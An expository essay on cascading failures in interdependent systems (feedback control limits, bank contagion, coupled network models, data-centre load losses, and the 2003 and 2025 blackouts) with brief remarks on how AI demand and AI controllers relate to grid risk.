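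A map of AI providers and their customers would probably show hubs, since many organisations rent models from the same few companies. We cannot judge how dangerous these hubs are from the experiments by Albert and colleagues. The experiments measured only whether paths between nodes remained and how long they were, so they did not model overload in the remaining nodes. They also treated each network in isolation, although a router needs electricity from a grid that may itself need the router. An AI model can also fail by continuing to run but returning wrong answers, and removing a node from the network does not represent that kind of failure.

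### Feedback that suppresses some disturbances and amplifies others

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. For example, a controller can keep the water level in a tank steady by adjusting a valve. This works when demand drifts over several hours, because each correction arrives while the level is still off target. But if demand swings about as fast as the valve can respond, the extra water arrives when the level is already rising and makes the level's next swing larger.

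Engineers describe this behaviour with the sensitivity function S. At each frequency ω, |S(jω)| is the size of a disturbance with feedback divided by its size without feedback. A value of 0.1 means that feedback removes 90% of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. If L is the loop gain, which describes how a signal changes when it goes once round the loop of controller and equipment, then S = 1/(1 + L). Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, discuss a result by the engineer Hendrik Bode:

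∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = 0.

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Measured this way, total suppression and total amplification must be equal. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place raises it in another.

Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band of frequencies one unit wide. The suppression amounts to ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If the offsetting amplification is spread evenly over a band two units wide, disturbances there grow to about 3.2 times their size. Over a band ten units wide, they grow by only 26%. Designers would therefore like to spread the amplification widely, but this requires equipment that responds accurately at very high frequencies, which is rarely practical.

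The equation holds under these conditions:

- The system is linear, so a disturbance twice as large produces a response twice as large.
- Its behaviour does not change over time.
- The loop is stable with feedback, and its parts are also stable without it.
- The loop gain falls off fast enough at high frequencies. In technical terms, L has at least two more poles than zeros, which are the values of s at which L(s) becomes infinite or zero.

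If the equipment is unstable on its own, like a rocket balancing on its thrust, the integral equals π times the sum of the real parts of the unstable poles. This sum is positive, so amplification must exceed suppression. If the loop gain falls off more slowly, suppression can exceed amplification. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example L = (s + 1)/s², for which the integral is −π/2. Feedback still amplifies fast disturbances here, but by less than it suppresses slow ones. In the simple loop L = k/(s + 1), with k positive, feedback amplifies no disturbances. Real equipment usually has enough additional delay to rule out such ideal behaviour.

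The amplification that Bode's result requires is harmless at frequencies where no disturbances occur, so a good engineer puts it there, much as the forester leaves large patches where sparks are rare. It becomes dangerous if disturbances begin to occur at those frequencies, for instance because new equipment on the same network switches on and off at a different rhythm.

Software controllers usually take measurements at fixed intervals instead of continuously. In a companion paper, Emami-Naeini and de Roover derive the equivalent constraint for such systems, which again depends on the unstable poles. The equation does not apply exactly to a neural-network controller, because the network is generally non-linear and its behaviour changes over time if it continues to learn. A smooth, fixed network should face nearly the same limit close to a steady operating point, where its responses are roughly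 proportional to the disturbance. This is inferred from the mathematics, not observed in an AI-run plant. When a language model only advises an engineer, there is usually no well-defined loop gain to put into the equation.

### Banks that share losses

Economists have long disagreed about whether banks are safer when they lend to many others. Allen and Gale argued in 2000 that dense links spread a loss thinly over many creditors. Vivier-Lirimont argued in 2006 that more trading partners make a general collapse more likely. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that either view can be right, depending on the size of the shock.

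Their basic model has n banks, each of which owes the other banks as much in total as they owe it. A bank normally earns a, and before it repays other banks it must pay v to senior creditors such as depositors, employees and the tax office. The remainder, a − v, is its cushion. One bank then suffers a loss of size ε. The critical size is

ε* = n(a − v),

the sum of all the cushions. Suppose that debts between banks are large enough for losses to spread. If ε is below ε*, the safest network is the complete one, in which every bank owes the same amount to every other bank. The most fragile is a ring, in which each bank owes everything to a single neighbour. If ε is above ε*, all banks fail in both of these networks, and a network of groups with only weak links between them is safer.

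In an example with ten banks, each bank earns 15, owes 14 to senior creditors and owes 100 to other banks. Each has a cushion of 1, so ε* is 10. The table shows how many banks fail, including the one that suffers the original loss.

| Network | Loss of 7.5 | Loss of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 1 | 10 |
| Ring | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, each complete | 5 | 5 |

After a loss of 7.5, the affected bank uses up its cushion and is still 6.5 short. In the complete network, its nine creditors share the shortfall and lose about 0.72 each, which their cushions can absorb. In the ring, a single neighbour takes the whole 6.5, absorbs 1 and passes on 5.5, and the losses continue round the ring until seven banks have failed. A loss of 12 exceeds all the cushions combined, so every bank in the complete network fails, whereas five survive if the banks are split into two separate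 groups.

Separating the banks does not reduce the loss of 12. When all ten banks fail, their cushions cover 10 and senior creditors lose 2. With two separate groups, only five cushions are available and senior creditors lose 7. The separation protects the other banks partly at the expense of depositors at the bank hit by the shock, which a count of bank failures does not show.

Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England conjectured in 2009 that connections absorb shocks within a certain range and transmit them beyond it, and the result confirms this within the model. The basic version assumes that the banks are equally exposed, that only one suffers a direct loss, and that investments are worthless if a bank has to abandon them early. Acemoglu and colleagues relax the last two assumptions later in the paper. The result depends on the possibility of default, because if losses simply spread in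 proportion, the ring is as stable as any other network of equally exposed banks. In a 2013 working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues also found that banks may create fragile networks because they consider how their failure would affect their immediate creditors but ignore the effects further away.

Only part of this carries over to AI services. If one AI provider fails and its customers move to rivals, those rivals share the extra load much as the banks share a loss. Dense links between customers and providers would then help until the rivals ran out of spare capacity. But a fault in the model itself does not shrink as more customers share it. If a provider releases a model that misreads medical scans, a hospital that uses it gets the same errors whether the provider has ten customers or ten thousand.

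## How failure passes between networks that depend on each other

Albert and colleagues removed nodes from one network at a time. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other. They showed that such a pair can collapse suddenly after damage that either network would survive alone.

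### Two networks in which every node needs a partner

The model contains a power grid and a communications network with the same number of nodes. Within each network, links join the nodes at random. Each power station also needs one particular computer for control, and that computer needs the same station for electricity. A node works only if its partner works and if it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network. A failure then spreads as follows:

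1. A random event destroys some of the power stations, and their partner computers stop.
2. The damage cuts some surviving stations off from the grid's largest cluster. These stations stop, and so do their partners.
3. The communications network has now lost more nodes, so some of its remaining computers fall outside its largest cluster. They stop, along with their partner stations.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more nodes drop out.

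The failure keeps returning because the two networks have different layouts. A station in the middle of the grid may depend on a computer at the edge of the communications network. If the layouts were identical, the same nodes would lose their connection in both networks and the process would end after step 2.

Let p be the share of nodes left after the initial event, P the share still working at the end, and k the average number of links that a node has within its own network. For two large random networks with the same k,

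P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

Here e^(−kP) is the probability that none of a node's links leads to a working node, so 1 − e^(−kP) is the probability that the node stays connected. The expression is squared because the node must stay connected in both networks. For a single network, the same reasoning gives P = p(1 − e^(−kP)). The table shows the results for k = 4.

| Nodes left after the initial event | Still working in a single network | Still working in the coupled pair |
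|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and falls apart only when 25% of its nodes (1/k) are left. The coupled pair collapses when about 61% (2.4554/k) are left. At that point, about 31% of the nodes (1.2564/k) still work, and slightly more damage leaves none working.

The collapse takes time, and it slows down partway through before speeding up again. Suppose that 60% of the nodes survive the initial event, just below the threshold, and count a round each time one of the networks loses the nodes that have become disconnected. After three rounds, 39% of the nodes still work. The losses then become smaller, and the eighth round removes only 1.4% of the original nodes, leaving 30%. An operator watching up to this point could reasonably conclude that the failure was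 dying out. But the losses then grow again. Only 11% of the nodes still work after the fourteenth round, and the rest fail in the fifteenth.

When damage is close to the threshold for collapse, whether the networks survive depends on chance. When Buldyrev and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 128,000 nodes each and damage slightly above that threshold, some pairs disintegrated and others stabilised.

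Hubs protect a single network against random failures but make a coupled pair more vulnerable to them. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node loses its last link. Hubs also leave fewer links for the other nodes. If the average is fixed at four links per node, a network with a few very large hubs must contain many nodes with only one or two links, and these fail first.

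All of this assumes that each node needs exactly one partner and has no substitute for it, that no node has a battery, and that every node outside the largest cluster stops working. But a real town with its own generator can sometimes keep its lights on after it loses its connection to the rest of the grid.

### Partial dependence

In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) relaxed the first assumption by letting only some nodes depend on the other network. The pair still collapses abruptly when dependence is strong on both sides, but when dependence is weak the working part shrinks gradually to nothing, even though failures still pass back and forth.

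One case resembles electricity and communications networks, where every computer needs the grid but only some power stations need a computer. If the two networks have the same average number of links, the collapse is no longer abrupt when fewer than about 21% of the stations depend on computers. When that average is four and 21% of stations depend on computers, the communications network fails if about 46% of the stations survive the initial event, compared with 61% under full dependence. About 20% of the stations still work at that point. An engineer could therefore make a collapse less likely and less sudden by giving most power stations a way to run without outside data, even if every computer still relied on the grid.

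This result assumes that links join nodes at random, regardless of distance, but power lines and cables mostly connect places that are close together. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines two square lattices whose nodes link only to their neighbours. A single lattice falls apart gradually, when about 59% of its nodes remain, while two fully dependent lattices collapse when about 83% remain. In these lattices any amount of dependence makes the collapse abrupt, so there is no safe level like the 21% in the random networks. Real grids also have long-distance lines, so they fall between a lattice and a random network. Reducing dependence helps in both cases, but we can't assume that a modest reduction is enough to prevent a sudden collapse.

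### Links that carry load

A connection to another network can also relieve load. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) models load as grains of sand that fall on random nodes. Each node can hold as many grains as it has links. A node with too many grains topples and sends one to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. A few grains disappear along the way, so the network does not keep filling up.

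Brummitt and colleagues connected two such networks. When they raised the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance of a cascade covering more than half of one network fell by 70%, because the neighbour absorbed part of the load. With still more links, large cascades became more frequent again, because the neighbour could send its own load across more easily and each new link raised the amount of load the system could hold and later release.

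The number of links that is best for one network is not best for the pair, because adding links makes cascades across the whole system larger. It also makes small cascades within each network more frequent. If the two networks differ, for instance in how often cascades start, at most one of them can have the number of links that suits it. These results come from a simplified model. Its predictions matched simulations on the layouts of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, which had 439 and 504 nodes and only eight lines between them. However, both the model and the simulations represent load as grains of sand, which do not move like electricity.

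Brummitt and colleagues view coupling more favourably than Buldyrev and colleagues do, mainly because they study a different kind of link. In their sandpile model, a link carries excess load away from a node that can work without it, whereas a node in Buldyrev and colleagues' model fails if it loses its partner. A second power line between two regions is closer to the sandpile link, and a power station's only control link may be closer to the kind Buldyrev and colleagues study.

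### Objections from power engineering

When a substation fails, the power it carried shifts to other routes according to the laws of electric circuits and may overload a line hundreds of miles away. The rule that a node works if it belongs to the largest cluster does not account for this. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) tested how much this matters by removing up to ten nodes from models of 40 areas of the grid in eastern North America. They compared the size of the resulting blackout with connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach.

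The two measures agreed on broad trends, such as the greater harm from targeted attacks. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes. But the measures did not agree on individual cases. Their correlation was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, and many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues also used a simplified calculation of power flow. Their result undermines the cluster rule as a guide to which failures are dangerous, but they studied single grids, so it doesn't settle whether coupling to a second network helps or harms.

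In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) started with a 2,383-node model of the Polish grid and built a communications network by copying the grid's layout and moving 10% of the links at random. They then removed 5% of the nodes and varied the share of grid nodes paired with a communications node. In their models, a control centre uses the communications network to find overloaded lines and reduces supply or demand at selected places before more lines fail. They compared three versions, which differ in how a failure passes from one network to the other.

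| Version | What happens when a failure reaches the other network | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communications nodes have reliable batteries and keep working through a power failure. | Makes the grid more robust |
| Non-ideal | A communications node is more likely to fail the more of the local electricity demand has been cut off. | Makes the grid more robust |
| Vulnerable | Generators and customers at a node lose service as soon as its communications partner fails. | Makes the grid less robust |

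In the first two versions, the grid did best when every node had a partner. Korkali and colleagues also ran the cluster model on the same network, and there the grid did best with no coupling. The cluster model includes the harm that a communications link can do but omits the benefit that engineers install it to provide.

The disagreement is therefore about what a power station does when it loses its data link. The link is mostly a benefit if the station keeps running on its last settings or under local control, but a danger if the station shuts down. According to Korkali and colleagues, industry standards are meant to prevent such shutdowns, and most control systems for modern grids have backup batteries. However, their favourable result depends on the optimistic assumption that the control centre always has correct measurements and chooses the best action. A controller with false data,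 whether conventional software or AI, could cut supply in the wrong place, though the simulations contain no AI.

### The Italian blackout of 2003

The paper in Nature illustrated the model with the blackout that hit almost all of Italy on 28 September 2003. It described how the shutdown of power stations disabled parts of the Internet, which caused more stations to shut down. It applied the model to maps of the Italian grid and an Italian computer network, rather than reconstructing the events of that night. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a review with the same title as the Nature paper, contains a similar example in which one station's failure spreads through servers to other stations and blacks out more than half of the system.

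The association of European grid operators, then called UCTE, investigated the blackout and found a different sequence of events. At 3:01 a.m., current jumped from a heavily loaded Swiss power line to a tree, and the line disconnected. Attempts to reconnect it failed, and a second Swiss line took up part of its load and became overloaded. About ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss coordination centre telephoned the Italian grid operator and asked it to reduce imports. Italy did, but the reduction came too late and was too small. At 3:25 the second line also failed after contact with a tree. The other lines into Italy disconnected within seconds, and the Italian grid collapsed less than three minutes later because too many of its own power stations shut down.

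UCTE did not list the loss of a data network among the causes. The cascade spread through overloaded lines and then generators, all within the electricity system. The blackout certainly switched off communications equipment, but this shows only that communications depended on power. The mutual model would fit only if losing that equipment had then shut down more stations, and the investigators explained the cascade without this step.

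The Italian case is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism it is supposed to illustrate. It gives some support to Korkali and colleagues, because the telephone worked and the operators had 24 minutes to act. Faster information about the overloaded line, or a control system that cut Italian demand automatically, might have prevented the collapse. The mathematics is still correct for any pair of networks that meets its assumptions.

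### Data centres that leave the grid to protect themselves

Computing and electricity depend on each other today, though not equally. A data centre cannot run for long without the grid or its own generators. The grid depends on data links, but its control systems usually have batteries. Large data centres also affect the grid as customers, because supply and demand must match from moment to moment and the grid has to react when one of them suddenly stops drawing power.

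At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt power line against lightning failed in Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centres. The line's controls disconnected it and then automatically tried to reconnect it three times from each end, in case the fault had been temporary. The fault was permanent, so the attempts caused further short circuits. Within 82 seconds, the voltage in the area dropped six times to between 25% and 40% of its normal level, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time. This account of the failure comes from *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a January 2025 review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's large power grids.

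About 1,500 megawatts of demand then disappeared from the grid, all of it from data centres. They had switched to backup power, which worked as intended, and no utility had disconnected them. *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation (Bauer, 2025), reports losses at about 60 separate data-centre connections at 25 to 30 substations, ranging from 2 to 85 megawatts each.

The data centres' backup systems differed in how they returned to the grid. Systems with batteries usually switch back by themselves once the voltage recovers, which takes milliseconds. Systems that combine a flywheel with a diesel engine generally stay on their own power until a person switches them back. NERC also found a control scheme that counts voltage drops. Typically, after three drops within one minute, it moves the data centre to backup power until staff reconnect it by hand.

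The first three drops came at 0, 0.5 and 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and this counting scheme. Each is reasonable on its own, since many power line faults are brief enough that reconnecting usually restores service, and operators who see repeated voltage drops have good reason to expect more. If the drops had been more than 30 seconds apart, no minute would have contained three, and the scheme would not have acted. This is an unplanned interaction in Perrow's sense, between equipment owned by different companies.

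The immediate effects were mild. When demand disappears, generators briefly produce too much, so frequency and voltage rise. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of its normal level, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that had been raising it. NERC saw no serious danger in either, but warned that the risk would grow as loads got larger.

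The event contains only part of the loop that Buldyrev and colleagues described. A grid fault affected the data centres, and their disconnection affected the grid. For a cascade, the rise in voltage would have had to disconnect more customers or generators, and NERC reports no such step. Suppose that each megawatt lost causes the loss of another g megawatts. If g is below 1, an initial loss of 1,500 megawatts grows to a total of 1,500/(1 − g), which is 1,875 megawatts at g = 0.2 and 3,000 at g = 0.5. At g = 1 or above, the losses no longer die out by themselves. In a real grid, g would change with the weather, the time of day and the amount of sensitive load nearby, so we can infer little about the next event from one mild one.

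NERC's review documents a sudden loss of data-centre load but does not specify how much of it came from AI. The inference that AI will make such losses larger is strong, because AI is a main cause of the growth in data centres and the effect on the grid depends on the megawatts lost, regardless of what the computers were doing.

### Larger events and new rules

Similar losses had already occurred in Texas, where cryptocurrency mines were the main concern. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) summarises a NERC review of 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025. Mines cut their consumption by between 17% and 95% within milliseconds of a fault that the grid's protection had cleared normally. Grid operators had expected them to stay fully connected, according to *Considering Voltage-Sensitive Crypto Load Reductions*, a notice from Texas RE, the regional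 reliability body.

The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026, again in Northern Virginia. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts the loss at 3.8 gigawatts, more than two and a half times that of 2024 and a record for PJM, the regional grid operator. An early Russian account, ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*, based on the trade publication Datacenter Knowledge, gives more than 3 gigawatts, or about 3% of PJM's demand at the time. A power line at Ashburn had disconnected automatically and was back within minutes. Dominion Energy, the local utility, said the data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power (Shafaqna, *Sudden power outage at Virginia data centers*, 2026). Instruments registered the disturbance as far away as Chicago, but the grid as a whole remained reliable.

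Large customers can cause as much trouble by reconnecting to the grid as by disconnecting. If 3 gigawatts of demand returned within seconds, the grid would have a sudden shortage of power instead of a surplus. NERC therefore advised grid operators to agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect. Reconnecting manually in 2024 probably helped, because it spread the returning load over hours.

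*Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026) explains that grid planners have traditionally worried about power stations failing and have treated customers as fairly predictable. Their models reflect this assumption. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand* reports that NERC examined 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance. Some of these data centres may well stay connected, but an operator who does not know which ones will disconnect has to keep reserves for a much larger loss.

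NERC issued a warning in September 2025 and concluded from the replies that grid companies lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026 it issued its highest-level alert, with seven actions covering modelling, measurement, testing and protection settings. On 16 July, six days before the record event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards for computing loads by the end of the year. NERC must also propose criteria for registering the owners of these loads, which would make data centre owners directly answerable for reliability for the first time. A plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027.

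The proposed standards went to NERC's board in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's standards become binding only once FERC approves them.

Much of the dispute concerns ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told SAN that rules should respect the technical limits of data-centre equipment and not single out one industry. An owner who disconnects early protects expensive computers and avoids interrupting service, but the resulting rise in voltage affects everyone nearby. Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar problem among banks. Ride-through rules would make owners accept some risk to their equipment, or pay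 for batteries that can absorb a voltage drop without leaving the grid.

Texas is likely to provide the first practical test of these rules. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, writes that the first facilities built to the state's new standard are about to start operating and regards them as proof that firm rules do not slow the market. Cooper runs ON.energy, which supplies this market. For now, the facilities can show only that developers accept the rule. Grid operators will learn whether it works when a nearby line fails and they see how much of the load stays connected.

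## How overload spreads through a power grid

When a power line fails, the electricity it carried moves automatically to other lines almost instantly. Current divides among the available routes according to how easily it can flow through each, regardless of how much each line can safely carry. An overloaded line heats up, expands and sags, and may touch a tree. Losing a generator has a similar effect, because replacement power has to come over other lines.

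Protective relays measure current and voltage and disconnect equipment when the readings indicate danger. An overcurrent relay acts when the current stays above a set limit. A distance relay divides voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low ratio usually means a fault nearby. But a heavy overload can produce similar readings. If the voltage falls by 10% and the current doubles, the ratio drops to 45% of its earlier value, and the relay may disconnect an undamaged line.

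Each relay protects expensive equipment, such as large transformers that can take more than a year to replace. But a relay acts on local measurements, and every disconnection adds load to the remaining equipment. Overloaded groups of servers can fail in a similar way.

### The rule of one loss

Grid operators guard against cascades with the N-1 rule, which requires a grid of N elements to keep working within its limits after losing any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator.

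Suppose three identical lines connect two regions. Each can carry 1,000 megawatts, and together they carry 1,800. If one fails, the other two carry 900 each, so the grid satisfies the rule. If a second fails before anyone reduces the flow, the last line would have to carry all 1,800 megawatts, and its relay disconnects it. After the first failure, even though no customer has noticed anything, the operators must cut the flow to 1,000 megawatts so that the grid can survive another loss. They usually do this by changing which power stations run.

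Extending the rule to every pair of losses would be very expensive. A grid with 10,000 elements has nearly 50 million pairs, and protecting against all of them would leave far more capacity idle. Planners usually cover only a few likely pairs, such as two lines on the same towers. For the rest, they rely on failures being independent and far enough apart in time for operators to respond.

A Czech incident shows what can happen when a second problem comes too soon after the first. According to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators that succeeded UCTE, a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt line and the grid withstood the loss. A couple of minutes later, generation in one area unexpectedly fell. Other lines became overloaded and one disconnected, followed by the area's last two connections to the rest of the grid.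 The isolated area had far too little generation to meet its demand. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers to keep the others supplied, could not stop the frequency from falling, and the area blacked out.

### Counting failures

In a 2004 paper, *A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure*, Ian Dobson, Benjamin Carreras and David Newman described cascades as a branching process in which each failure causes an average of m further failures. If m is below 1, the expected total number of failures from one initial failure is 1/(1 − m). The same formula applies to the megawatts lost when data centres leave the grid.

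The table assumes that the number of further failures varies randomly around m in the standard way for rare independent events (a Poisson distribution).

| Average further failures (m) | Expected total | Chance of at least 10 failures | Chance of at least 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4% | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19% | 1.7% |
| 1.0 | No finite value | 26% | 8% |

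Between m = 0.5 and m = 0.9, the expected total number of failures grows fivefold, but the chance of a very large cascade grows by a factor of many millions. Operators might notice little of this from day to day, because even at m = 0.9 about 41% of initial failures cause no others. Above m = 1, some cascades still die out early, while the rest grow until no equipment is left to disconnect. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) describes the result as two separate groups, small cascades and very large ones.

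The value of m depends mainly on how heavily the grid is loaded, because a line with plenty of spare capacity can take on extra load when a neighbouring line fails. The model leaves out where failures happen and keeps m constant, although in a real cascade m may rise as equipment goes out of service. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how often large cascades should occur than for predicting how a particular one will spread.

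### What blackout records show

In a 2004 paper, Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole analysed 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 and found that their sizes roughly fitted a power law. In 2009, Hines, Apt and Talukdar found no decline in the frequency of large US blackouts between 1984 and 2006.

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (Mark Newman, a different physicist) tested a related record of 211 US blackouts from 1984 to 2002, measured by the number of customers affected. The best-fitting power law started at about 230,000 customers. According to that fit, about 5% of blackouts above that size would affect at least 2.3 million customers. If each additional 230,000 customers instead reduced the frequency by the same factor as the first, the share would be about 0.03%. However, only 59 blackouts were large enough for the fit, and other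 distributions with many large events fitted about as well.

Carreras and his colleagues suggested that the pattern arises because grids drift towards the critical point, m = 1. Demand grows and uses up spare capacity, which raises m. Blackouts then prompt companies to strengthen the grid, which lowers m again. Physicists call this kind of drift self-organised criticality. If grids do behave this way, an upgrade helps only until rising demand uses up the new capacity.

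*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* calls this explanation a conjecture and says it is unclear how the process would work. Carlson and Doyle's model of optimised protection also produces many large failures without any such drift. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart offered another explanation in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020). City sizes follow a power law, so cutting off cities at random would produce blackout sizes that also follow one. Blackout records cannot show which explanation is right, since several mechanisms would produce much the same distribution, but they do give planners good reason to expect blackouts far larger than the typical one.

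Data centres built for AI add to demand, which reduces spare capacity where new lines come late. We infer from the model that this moves a grid closer to m = 1. Operators can offset this by limiting flows or refusing new connections.

### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 cut 61,800 megawatts of demand and affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began in northern Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy.

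The Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators' screens did not show the failure, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was in order. The server that ran the software failed at 2:41. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again.

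Meanwhile, three 345-kilovolt lines failed after touching trees. The first failed at 3:05 while carrying only 44% of its rated load, because FirstEnergy had let the trees beneath it grow too tall. The next two failed at 3:32 and 3:41, at 88% and 93% of their ratings. North American rules gave operators 30 minutes after a loss to make the grid secure against the next one. The second line failed before that time was up, and FirstEnergy's operators had not started because they did not know about the first. Neighbouring companies telephoned to ask about disturbances, but the operators saw nothing on their screens to confirm them. The regional coordinator should have provided a second view of the grid, but it had problems with its own analysis software for much of the afternoon.

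Power shifted to weaker 138-kilovolt lines, and these began to fail as well. At 4:05:57, a distance relay disconnected another important 345-kilovolt line, Sammis–Star, although it had no fault. The line was overloaded and its voltage was low, and this combination triggered the relay as a short circuit would. The cascade then spread too fast for people to intervene, and more than 500 generating units had shut down by 4:13.

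The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis–Star failed could have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the demand that was eventually lost. The software failure deprived the operators of the hour in which they could have made this choice, although it did not overload any line. The alarm system was conventional software, but an AI monitoring tool that failed without any visible sign could leave operators just as uninformed, though this is an inference from the 2003 case.

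### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025 in a cascade driven by high voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as Europe's worst blackout in more than two decades and the first caused by high voltage. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026.

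The mechanism involves reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so their voltage tends to be high. Large power stations can counter this by absorbing more reactive power as the voltage rises.

Under Spanish rules at the time, wind and solar plants instead absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the useful power they produced. Suppose a group of plants absorbs 20 units of reactive power for every 100 megawatts of output. If output falls by 500 megawatts, the group absorbs 100 fewer units, and the voltage rises just as the lines are becoming less loaded. If the voltage rises far enough, relays disconnect some plants to protect them. Those plants then stop absorbing reactive power, which raises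 the voltage further.

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reconstructs the sequence from the panel's report. In the half hour before the collapse, there were two periods when power and voltage swung rhythmically. Operators calmed these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. From 12:32 p.m., large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts and the voltage began to climb. Some small rooftop solar systems probably also disconnected then, unseen by the operators.

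Three larger losses followed, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's media briefing.

| Time | Generation lost | Location |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |

Each loss was larger than the one before, as in a branching process with m above 1, although these totals don't show which disconnection caused which. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* reports that Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18. That was 21 seconds after the first loss. The peninsula then fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and the alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21.

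The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Some generators were required to stay connected only up to 435, which left almost no margin. Some plants had relays that disconnected them below the required voltage, or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. Only about 58% of this capacity was connected at 12:32, partly because operators had switched some reactors off when the voltage was low during the oscillations and had no time to reconnect them.

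Automatic defences worked as designed, and load shedding disconnected customers in both countries when the frequency fell. But engineers had built load shedding for a shortage of generation, where removing demand restores the balance. In an overvoltage cascade, removing demand also reduces the load on the lines and disconnects equipment that absorbs reactive power, so it can raise the voltage. Power Magazine notes that load shedding often disconnects solar plants along with the customers on the same local network. The panel recommended automatic switching of shunt reactors, renewable plants that regulate voltage, and defences that respond to rapid voltage changes.

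Inertia is the tendency of heavy rotating generators to resist changes in frequency. The panel's simulations showed that much more of it would not have kept the peninsula synchronised with the rest of the European grid, although many commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, also rejects the claim that Spain simply had too much renewable energy. Renewable plants could have regulated voltage, but the rules did not require them to.

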